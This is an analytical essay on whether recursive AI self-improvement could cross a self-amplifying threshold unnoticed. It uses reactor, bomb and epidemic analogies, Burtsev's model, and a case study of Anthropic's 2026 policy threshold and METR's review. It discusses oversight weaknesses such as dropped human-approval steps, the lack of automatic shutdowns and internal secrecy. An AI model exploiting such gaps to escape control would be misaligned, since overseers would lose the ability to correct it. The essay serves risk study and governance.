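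The delay helps only while the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction by themselves. With uranium-235, they can once k exceeds about 1.0065. The reactor is then prompt critical, and the reaction grows at the speed of the prompt neutrons because it no longer depends on the late ones. A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example in which power would rise by a factor of 2 × 10^86 in one second, which it calls "difficult to control". (Operators of one type of research reactor deliberately go prompt critical in short pulses, but it uses specially designed fuel.) Fermi's k of 1.0006 was less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

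### What plays these parts in AI research

Yudkowsky brought Fermi's nuclear pile into the debate about self-improving AI in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), to show that a very regular process can still change its behaviour abruptly. When the neutron multiplication factor (k) is 0.9994, each stray neutron leads to about 1,700 neutrons in all and the reaction levels off. Adding a few more bricks raises k to 1.0006, and the reaction keeps growing. Someone who had watched the builders add 56 layers without incident might have expected the 57th to be much the same.

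The feedback gain of AI research corresponds to k, and Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is an attempt to define that gain. But Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. One fission is much like another, while a programmer or an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. They have to find a new improvement each time, so the gain can change with every pass through the loop.

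In AI research, unlike in the Chicago pile, the thing that grows also affects the gain. The pile's k depended on the bricks, the rods and the weather. At such low power, multiplying the neutrons a thousandfold did not change k, so Fermi could set it to 1.0006 and hold it there. No one can fix the gain in AI research this way, because a better model may be able to do more of the research, which raises the gain, and developing that model may have used up the easy discoveries, which lowers it.

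Test scores, time horizons and records of how fast engineers work are roughly AI's equivalent of neutron counters. Fermi's readings were easier to interpret because a given amount of uranium emits stray neutrons at a steady rate, so he could tell how much of a rise came from multiplication. AI companies keep adding staff and chips while they measure their progress, which makes it harder to tell how much of that progress comes from AI improving AI. Fermi would have had the same problem if someone had kept adding an unknown number of neutron sources.

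The delays in AI research are much longer than those in a reactor. Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, compares a reactor's delayed neutrons to the months a company needs to train a model, the three to four years it takes to build a chip factory, and the points where a person has to approve the next step. He argues that these delays keep the loop slow enough for institutions to respond, but that the delays are getting shorter. Researchers are trying to build AI that improves while in use, without waiting for the next training run, and a company that drops an approval step can move faster than its rivals.

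He is right that many of these delays are choices, which managers could shorten to meet a deadline, whereas the 0.65% is a fixed property of uranium. But he doesn't measure how quickly the delays are shrinking, and the average delay may be the wrong thing to watch. A reactor is controllable because the neutrons released immediately by fission can't sustain the reaction alone.

The equivalent for AI would be a gain below one in the fast loops, such as an agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions. Suppose two companies each have a total gain of 1.1. At the first, 0.8 comes back after a day through the fast loops and 0.3 after six months through newly trained models. The fast loops would die out without the slow one, so the pace depends on the slow one, and the improvements grow about 2.2-fold a year. At the second company, 1.05 comes back after a day and 0.05 after six months. If nothing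 else limited it, this loop would grow more than 50-million-fold in a year. These numbers are invented, and Ord's view that very fast loops soon run out of improvements suggests that real companies are more like the first. But the gain of the fast loops alone would be worth measuring, because it could rise above one even if training runs took as long as before.

Stopping the loop is straightforward inside a single company, where managers can cancel a training run or shut down the agents. But AI research has no automatic shutdown mechanism like the one in Chicago. There, a magnet held a weighted safety rod out of the pile, and an electrical circuit released the rod when the neutron count passed a limit. AI companies have policy thresholds, but people have to decide whether a model has reached one and what to do about it.

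Some restrictions would also work less like a control rod than they seem to. A cadmium rod lowers k, but in Burtsev's basic model, cutting a company's staff or compute slows its progress without lowering the gain, so a self-amplifying loop would keep amplifying itself at a slower pace. To lower the gain, the company would have to keep some AI-made improvements from reaching the next system, for instance by having people check them and reject many. This conclusion depends on the model. If research needs compute and labour in nearly fixed proportions, holding compute fixed would eventually stop the acceleration too.

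The most serious gap is in theoretical understanding. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an experiment with few conventional safeguards. It had no containment building and took place in the middle of a city, and Compton avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. The essay concludes that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well.

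This is fair about AI but slightly understates the value of the control rods. Fermi had three sets, one of them tied to a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. In the false alarm before lunch, a mistake in the settings shut the pile down harmlessly. If Fermi's theory had been slightly wrong, this equipment might well have saved the experiment. AI companies could build its equivalent before anyone has a good theory of the loop.

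### Why the bomb was such a sudden advance

The sudden advance in explosives that came with nuclear weapons is not further evidence that AI will take off suddenly, as Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. This was a jump in a technology over several years, whereas the pile analogy is about the change in one lump of material when it passes its critical size.

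The jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons had little to do with chain reactions, since older explosives also work by chemical chain reactions. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there is no source of energy in between that engineers could have used first. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI.

Most of the jump in explosive power came from discovering a new source of energy, although critical size might seem to explain both jumps because it rules out small, feeble nuclear bombs that could have filled the gap. Grace points out that nobody knew about fission until 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful throughout those years, explosives would still have advanced as much in that time as in about a thousand years at their earlier pace.

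Grace's figures also show how fast a technology can improve without improving itself. From 1945 to 1960 the best explosive became about 1,100 times as effective, doubling roughly every year and a half. Governments achieved this with money and scientists because they feared each other. Rapid improvement in AI would therefore not prove that the loop had begun to amplify itself.

### How weapons differ from AI that does research

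A better AI model can work on its successor the day it is finished, and it may also earn the money to pay for that work. A warhead with twice the power gives its designers a test result and perhaps a bigger budget, but it can't do any of their calculations, and if the government stops paying, the weapons stop improving. This difference supports the argument, because it is the reason to take premise 1 seriously for AI when no one would for warheads.

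Nuclear tests are also harder to hide than AI research. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable to anyone nearby, and instruments can detect even an underground one from thousands of kilometres away, so a government that tests a bomb shows its rivals roughly what it can do. A company can train a model and use it for research without anyone outside the building knowing. This difference also supports the argument, though less than it might seem to, because nuclear weapons became easy to notice only long after the discovery that made them possible. The scientists in Chicago kept their reactor secret in the middle of a city, two and a half years before the first bomb test.

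A nuclear weapon can also serve its main purpose, deterrence, without being used. Governments have built tens of thousands of them, but no country has used one in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. A stored warhead also doesn't become more powerful. A trained AI model is just as harmless while it sits on a disk, but it brings its owner almost nothing there, so the owner has a strong reason to run it. A company that decides not to sell a model can still use it internally, which is the use that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and a model it considers too dangerous to release may be its best researcher.

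Nuclear material is scarce, and inspectors can count it. When Fermi's team built the pile, only about six tons of suitable uranium metal were available, so they filled most of the pile with uranium oxide. The plant that made plutonium for the bombs was expected to cost $350 million in the dollars of the time. Inspectors can still control weapons by monitoring a few kinds of factory and weighing their output. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which also comes from a few factories and uses a lot of electricity.

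But chips have many innocent uses, and better software lets them do more. If running costs fall 3.2-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, a stock of chips that was too small for some purpose would do about 33 times as much after three years. Limits on chips would therefore need regular tightening. Better design can also reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but only down to a physical limit. And unlike plutonium, a finished model is a file that can be copied, so anyone who steals a copy can run it on their own chips.

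Countries have also cut their nuclear stockpiles, from about 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, and South Africa dismantled all of its own. This is the most encouraging part of the comparison because it shows that governments, even enemies, can give up much of a powerful technology when each can check what the other has done. The cuts took decades, though, and the remaining weapons could still kill an enormous number of people. Existing warheads also played no part in designing new ones during negotiations, whereas a self-amplifying loop would keep advancing, and competition between developers would make the negotiations harder.

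On balance, the weapons comparison makes premise 4 more plausible for AI, because most of the things that helped governments limit nuclear weapons are weaker or missing. It provides very little evidence about premise 2. The history of nuclear physics, including its mistakes, is more useful for judging that premise.

### A safe calculation and a wrong one

During the Second World War, some physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to do the same, spreading the reaction across the planet. This was a question about feedback gain in a loop that nobody had ever started. Compton later called the prospect "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance.

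Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as a very high figure for how readily nitrogen nuclei react. They then compared the energy the burning air would produce with the energy it would radiate away. According to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses were always greater than the gains. A bomb would also have needed a volume of more than a thousand cubic metres to heat enough air for ignition even to be in question.

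The physicists were satisfied of this before the first test, but the written report came a year after it. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It remains a good model for a reassuring answer about AI, which would have to show that the gain stays below one even with the most dangerous plausible value for every part of the loop. Estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of one even at middling values, so the worst case is far from safe. AI also has no equivalent of the laws of radiation from which to calculate the losses.

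Eight years later, other experts badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to contribute very little, but it reacted too.

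Bravo's designers had a mature theory and years of experience with bombs, yet the yield was 2.5 times their best guess and nearly double their maximum. That error only made an explosion larger. The uncertainty about AI is at least as large. Tadepalli's interval for the returns to efficiency allows for an error of about the same size in either direction, which is enough to determine whether the loop slows down or accelerates.

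Bravo also shows two reasons why a mistake with a bomb is easier to recover from than one with an AI loop. The explosion used up or scattered its fuel and ended within moments, and everybody knew that something had gone wrong. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban such tests. In 1963 a treaty banned them in the atmosphere, under water and in space. If an AI loop turned out 2.5 times as strong as expected, people might not recognise the problem, because the only sign might be unusually good quarterly results.

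### Knowing where the threshold is

At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, scientists studied plutonium by bringing it close to criticality by hand. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, which raised k. The assembly went critical, and Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later Louis Slotin died in the same way, after working with the same amount of plutonium and a beryllium reflector. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the cause of both accidents as "Hand stacking reflector".

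The first accident involved about 10^16 fissions, which released roughly enough energy to bring a litre of water to the boil. There was no explosion and no damage to the equipment. Prompt criticality is closer to the critical threshold in plutonium than in uranium, because only 0.21% of plutonium's neutrons are delayed, about a third of the share for uranium-235.

Both men knew the danger. Slotin had assembled the plutonium core of the first bomb. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* explains that the experiments were meant to go to the edge of a chain reaction without fully reaching it. Unlike AI researchers, these scientists had a good theory and knew where the threshold was, but they still crossed it by accident. They lacked equipment like Fermi's in Chicago, where the rods fell into the pile if something failed, so safety depended on the experimenter keeping his hands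 steady.

This weakens the idea that better measurement would make AI safe. Better measurement would help a company know how close it was to the threshold, but the company would still need a way to stop that worked when somebody made a mistake. The accidents also show that recognising a crossing isn't enough to survive it, since neither man could have moved fast enough.

### Months instead of milliseconds

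People would have far more time to react to an AI loop than to a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction with k at 1.001 doubles in 693 generations, which takes less than a second if each generation of prompt neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second. A loop with the same gain and a six-month pass would take nearly 350 years to double. Even with a gain of 1.5, which would ruin any reactor, the improvements would take about ten months to double in size. This slower growth is a strong reason to doubt that a point of no return would come at the threshold itself.

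But as Pesce points out, growth is fast or slow only relative to how quickly someone can respond. The reaction in Fermi's pile took about two minutes to grow 2.7-fold, and a falling control rod could stop it almost at once. A company that could shut down its research agents in an afternoon would have an even wider margin over a loop that doubles in ten months. A parliament that needed two years to pass a law would not have that margin, because with a gain of 1.5 and six-month passes, the improvements would be five times as large by the time it voted.

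Pesce proposes relying on insurers, who can raise the price of risky work without waiting for a parliament to act. This might discourage a careless company, but a higher premium is a weak restraint on one that expects to earn far more than the premium costs. A law that set limits in advance would be closer to Fermi's control rods, since an official could apply it as soon as a measurement passed the limit.

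The time available also depends on how long each pass takes. If passes shortened to a month and the gain stayed at 1.5, the same two years would contain 24 passes instead of four, and the improvements would grow about 17,000-fold.

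## Whether the threshold could be crossed without anyone noticing

Premise 3 holds that crossing the threshold leaves no mark that people would recognise at the time. In Chicago the people with the counters recognised it within minutes, because they knew what to count and roughly how the count should behave. AI researchers have less to go on. But people can miss a threshold for quite different reasons, and better measurement would remove only some of them:

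- Nobody measures the quantity that crosses it.
- Somebody measures it, but the result is ambiguous.
- A few insiders know, and nobody else does.
- People can identify the crossing only afterwards, from what happened next.

### How an epidemic hides

In an epidemic, the feedback gain is the reproduction number, which is how many other people each infected person infects on average. Suppose a new illness starts in a large city with ten cases, and each patient infects two others a week later, so the reproduction number is 2 throughout. The city's doctors already see about 10,000 people a week with coughs and fevers, and that number often varies by 1,000. The new illness adds 10 cases in its first week, then 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. It doesn't exceed the ordinary variation until the eighth week, when it adds 1,280.

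The city could miss those seven weeks in any of the four ways. Doctors may have no test for the illness, or only one that often confuses it with flu. One hospital may have worked out what is happening and kept quiet to avoid a panic. Or researchers may find the earliest cases a year later, in stored blood samples that nobody had reason to check earlier.

Crossing the threshold is even harder to see than early growth. Suppose an illness already causes 1,000 new cases a week, and cold weather raises its reproduction number from 0.95 to 1.05. The next week there are 1,050 new cases instead of 950. No doctor would notice the difference, although it means the illness is now spreading instead of dying out.

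Another difficulty is that nobody can examine a single improvement to an AI model and see how many later improvements it caused, whereas a doctor can test a single patient for infection.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev's model of AI research, published in August 2026, centres on a reproduction number for improvements. If an AI system gets slightly better at research, the whole laboratory could become more productive. The recursive gain, a, measures how much more productive it would become if none of the improvement were lost. In practice some is lost, because reviewers reject the AI's ideas, no computers are free to test them, or nobody builds them into the next model. The fraction that survives into the successor system is χ (the Greek letter chi).

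Meanwhile, the laboratory has used up one of the easier improvements. Frontier hardening, σ, measures how much less productive this makes further research. Dividing what comes back by what hardening takes away gives

R = χa/σ

The model also has a delay, τ, between an improvement and the more productive research it leads to. The delay affects how fast the process runs but not whether R is above 1.

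If a 1% improvement could make research 0.9% more productive, half of that gain survives, and hardening makes research 0.5% less productive, then R is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, and the effects of the improvement die away. If the company then reviews its AI's code faster, so that 60% of the gain survives, R rises to 0.54/0.5, or 1.08, and the loop crosses the threshold without any change to the AI model.

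This is why R above 1, which marks self-amplification, doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. χ can be high even when people check and integrate the AI's work, as long as they do it quickly. A highly autonomous agent still contributes little if most of its work fails the checks.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, Burtsev's R is the same as r, the returns to research, because σ has the same role as β in Jones's equation. A company that tried to calculate R would therefore face the same disagreements that put some estimates of r above one and others below it.

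Fast progress is not enough to show that R is above 1, because in Burtsev's basic model extra staff or compute speeds up research without changing R. Better agents aren't enough either, because a system can keep producing them while its method of improving them stays fixed, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out. Progress can also be slow when R is above 1, because a loop just above the threshold amplifies very slowly.

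### Eleven years to double

Near the threshold, the effect of a small extra improvement grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the speed at which capability is already rising. The product vσ is how fast hardening alone would reduce the productivity of research. Take vσ as 1 per year, which means that productivity would fall by 63% a year if nothing made up for it. (This would fit research costs that fall 3.2-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, and a σ of 0.86.) With R at 1.1 and a delay of half a year, the growth rate is

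1 × 0.1 / (1 + 1 × 1.1 × 0.5) = 0.065 per year

and the effect doubles in about 11 years.

With R at 0.9 instead, the same formula makes the effect shrink by about 7% a year. If a lucky idea puts a laboratory 10% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, its lead a year later would be about 10.7% with R at 1.1 and 9.3% with R at 0.9. To tell these apart, the laboratory would have to know to within about 1% where it would have been without the idea, in a year when its costs fell by more than two-thirds anyway. Nobody can do this at present, so even people looking for the crossing would not see it at first.

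### Burtsev's four scenarios

Burtsev also ran the model forward from 2026. His capability scale goes from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the current approach to research. He placed general AI, which is broadly competent across many kinds of task, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, general AI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to fit expert surveys. The scenarios differ only in the value of *a*.

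| Scenario | a | R at the start | Years to general AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has directly measured a, hardening or the rise in χ, so he assumed these values, and the dates based on them are not forecasts.

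Under smooth scaling R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback.

Only the weak scenario crosses the threshold from below. R passes 1 after nearly three years, peaks at about 1.06, and falls back below 1 about five years later because research has become harder. General AI is then still about five years away. Under his equations, the pace of progress changes by less than 2% between the crossing and the fall back. Without feedback it would have slowed by nearly 40% over the same range of capability, so the feedback prevents a slowdown. Someone who plotted capability against time would see an almost straight line and probably conclude that nothing unusual was happening, even though general AI would arrive in 13 years instead of 24.

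In the two faster scenarios, R is above 1 from the start, so there is no crossing to notice. But they show how long strong amplification could look ordinary. After one year of the rapid transition, progress is only about 8% faster than at the start. It is 45% faster after two years, more than twice as fast after three, and nearly six times as fast after four. General AI arrives six months later, and superintelligence less than six months after that.

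### Several laboratories together

A laboratory could measure its own gain perfectly and still not notice that the threshold had been crossed. Suppose that three laboratories each have a gain of 0.6 from their own improvements, and that each unit of improvement at one also causes 0.25 units at each of the others, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If all three improve by one unit, each then gets 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 units on the next pass. Improvement across the group is then self-amplifying, because 1.1 is greater than 1, even though each laboratory could correctly report its own gain as 0.6.

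Burtsev compares an open group of laboratories, which share a lot, with a closed group, which share little. In the open group, every laboratory is below 1 by itself, and he assumes 20% less research effort. Superintelligence still follows general AI within 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in the closed group. These figures also rest on assumptions, but the general result does not depend on them. If ideas move freely enough between laboratories, people who look at one laboratory at a time will not find the threshold.

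### What a measurement would leave open

Even if a company established that its gain was 1.1, it would not know what would happen next, because the gain can change as capability grows.

Ord reaches a stronger conclusion about growth that would go to infinity. He argues that, without strong assumptions about the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that such growth is under way. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen yet, and faster growth in one part can make up for slower growth in another. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would always stay finite, although many people would take those three months for the start of an infinite curve. It would still grow at least 300-fold in a year, which would itself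 be alarming.

He still counts returns above one as evidence for an explosion, but only weak evidence. He would also want to know how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. Near any borderline, small differences have large consequences and measurements are noisy, so he expects a loop's behaviour there to be extremely hard to predict. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) presents a more hopeful view and proposes tests on records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. Records of power may be the most useful of these, because we can infer something about the rest of the curve from a physical limit, but not from benchmark scores alone.

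Ord's result matters less to someone worried about the next five years. A rise in the gain from 0.8 to 1.1 in a year would be important regardless of how the curve behaved in the limit.

But people might still disagree about what the news meant. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off, and both groups could explain away evidence against them. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected slower progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress could blame poor software that somebody would soon fix. When AI took over more tasks, the second group could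 see the start of an acceleration, while the first could say that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in advance, and that new data may not settle the dispute.

I don't think this dispute can go on indefinitely, since a ten-year plateau or a tenfold speed-up would count against one side or the other, but it may be settled too late for the answer to matter.

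### The missing fire alarm

Some thresholds go unrecognised for social reasons. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of the eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

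Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that human-level AI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky also argued that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and even they can be badly wrong. By his account, Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three months before the first reactor went critical, Fermi knew that it was possible, but people outside the project had no way to know.

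This essay is about the arrival of human-level AI rather than a feedback gain of one, but its reasoning about ambiguous evidence and knowledge confined to insiders applies here too. A comment on the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. However long you have been rolling, you expect to need another 20 rolls, even just before the last one. The comparison fits a sudden breakthrough well, but it fits a slowly rising gain less well because each pass round the loop then provides a little information about the next.

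Grace (2021) replied that fire alarms do not work the way Yudkowsky supposes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. People ignore alarms in airports, hospitals and their own homes. She thinks people more often respond to "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", in which a few risk embarrassment early and make it easier for the rest. If so, fear of looking foolish would slow the response to AI but not prevent it. Grace admits that this process is not obviously adequate for the challenge.

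Matthew Barnett, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), argued that society had already begun to respond. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a British AI safety summit, hearings in Congress and a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction, all before AI had done much harm. He expected regulation to get stricter as capabilities visibly improved, and worried more that governments would regulate badly than that they would do nothing.

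He and Grace seem to me to have been right that people did not need an alarm to start worrying about AI. Action has been less steady, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A company can also create its own alarm by deciding in advance what measurement will make it act, as Anthropic has tried to do with its policy threshold.

### Whether a slow crossing leaves enough time

If a crossing is invisible because it is slow, people also have a long time to find it. In the imaginary city, an illness with a reproduction number of 2 takes nearly seven weeks to go from 10 new cases a week to 1,000, when it starts to stand out. With a reproduction number of 1.1, it takes about 48 weeks. The city then has another 24 weeks to respond before the slower illness reaches 10,000 cases a week, compared with little more than three weeks for the faster one. Both the hidden period and the time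 to respond are about seven times as long for the slower illness.

The AI loop that takes 11 years to double the effect of an improvement is likewise impossible to notice in its first year, because it has hardly any effect by then. With the same R and six-month delay, the effect would take at least about 3.6 years to double even if the company could hire and buy chips without limit. If the gain later rose, the acceleration would become easier to see. Burtsev thinks changes in the gain may become detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration.

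There may even be a warning before the threshold is crossed. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a simple model of the whole economy and find that explosive growth begins once AI has automated 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% is already enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, which people would surely notice. However, the model leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, so both percentages are probably too low, and including those bottlenecks might also change the gap between them.

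This is a strong reply to premise 3, but it is less reassuring about the years after the crossing, because the gain may not stay close to one. With the same assumptions as before (vσ at 1 per year and a half-year delay), the doubling time falls quickly as R rises:

| R | Time for the effect to double |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 11 years |
| 1.5 | about 2 years 4 months |
| 2 | about 16 months |

If R took a decade to go from 1.1 to 2, there would be plenty of warning, but it could happen much faster. Suppose χ is 0.5 because people have to approve every change the AI makes, and only half of the possible benefit survives. If a company dropped that step and the AI's work turned out to be good enough, χ could rise to nearly 1 and R from 1.1 to nearly 2.2. The managers would know they had changed the procedure, but they might not know it had nearly doubled R.

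The danger therefore depends on how soon slow amplification becomes fast, and estimates of that vary enormously. Davidson and colleagues say that near the threshold, economic output in their model may take many decades to go to infinity. A rough calculation that again ignores bottlenecks suggests this could happen within six years if software research were fully automated and other work slightly automated. A government could do much less in six years than in several decades, and the first year or two might look normal.

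Secrecy could further shorten the warning for everyone outside the companies. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside AI companies but has few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. Faster research could also widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public sees. The public might then have only months to respond to developments that insiders had watched for years.

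The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would show that human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an online discussion of the idea, raises the worry that there may not be enough time to prepare between these advances and the arrival of such AI. In that case, people have to start preparing before the canaries appear.

### What would have to be measured

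Burtsev's model gives a fairly definite list of things to find out:

- How much does a better model raise research productivity? A company could give randomly chosen teams an older model for a few weeks and compare their progress with everyone else's.
- How many of the AI's improvements survive into the next model? The company would have to record where each change came from and whether it was still there at the end.
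- How much harder is research getting? This means tracking how much work the same people with the same tools need for each further improvement of equal size.
- How long does an improvement take to come back as faster research?
- How much does progress at one company speed up research at the others?

METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which comments on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the first of these as the most uncertain. The fourth is probably the easiest, and Ord suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

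Some signs that are easier to measure would help in the meantime. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how companies divide their research spending between staff, AI agents and compute, whom they hire, the size of the tasks they hand over to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also arrange research tasks in a ladder, from writing code to running experiments, having ideas and setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. How quickly AI progresses on the lower rungs might therefore be the best early guide.

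Nearly all of this information is inside the companies. METR credits them with releasing a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, but lists much more that they could publish. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls public disclosure about how companies develop AI minimal, and recommends extending it to their progress in automating research and any incidents that occur in the process.

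If a company found that its gain had risen by about 0.3 with each of its last three models, it would have good reason to slow down and investigate, even if its measurements could not distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 and so could not show whether the latest gain was above or below one.

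## A threshold in practice: measuring the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. This is the best real-world test of premise 3 so far, because Anthropic had defined in advance what it was looking for and had far more data than any outsider.

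### What the policy threshold measures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published plan for handling the risks of its models, sets the policy threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the version in force since July 2026. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as the company would have made in two at the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. This doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it, but it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

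A company could double its pace of progress, and so meet the policy threshold, with a feedback gain below one, the level at which its loop would become self-amplifying. If people keep contributing at a steady rate, a gain of 0.6 is enough to raise the pace to 2.5 times its starting level. In Burtsev's scenario of weak self-amplification, the gain passes one while the pace hardly changes, so a company in that position would not come near the policy threshold.

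Anthropic sensibly chose a threshold it had some hope of measuring, but its announcement doesn't settle whether the feedback loop has begun to amplify itself.

### From August to November

Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered quite a while ago at the current pace. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

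METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. That is indeed less than 2, but anyone who read only the public sentence could just as easily have imagined 1.3. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentioned the acceleration but led with an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than the best one on sale.

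Later that autumn Anthropic published lower estimates than the one in its private report. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from Claude Opus 5.5's system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) and about 1.7 from a Haiku model's card.

The company's prospectus then changed twice in just over two weeks. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the policy threshold. The same amendment contained the company's quarterly results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) led with those rather than the admission.

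On 5 November, METR published its own assessment of the acceleration and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the policy threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

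On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the policy threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it told investors that the company did meet it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Both statements can be true because the first covers only that one model.

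If Anthropic did cross the policy threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to conclude that it had. At double the usual pace, it would have made nearly eight months' progress in that time.

### What METR found

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

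The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

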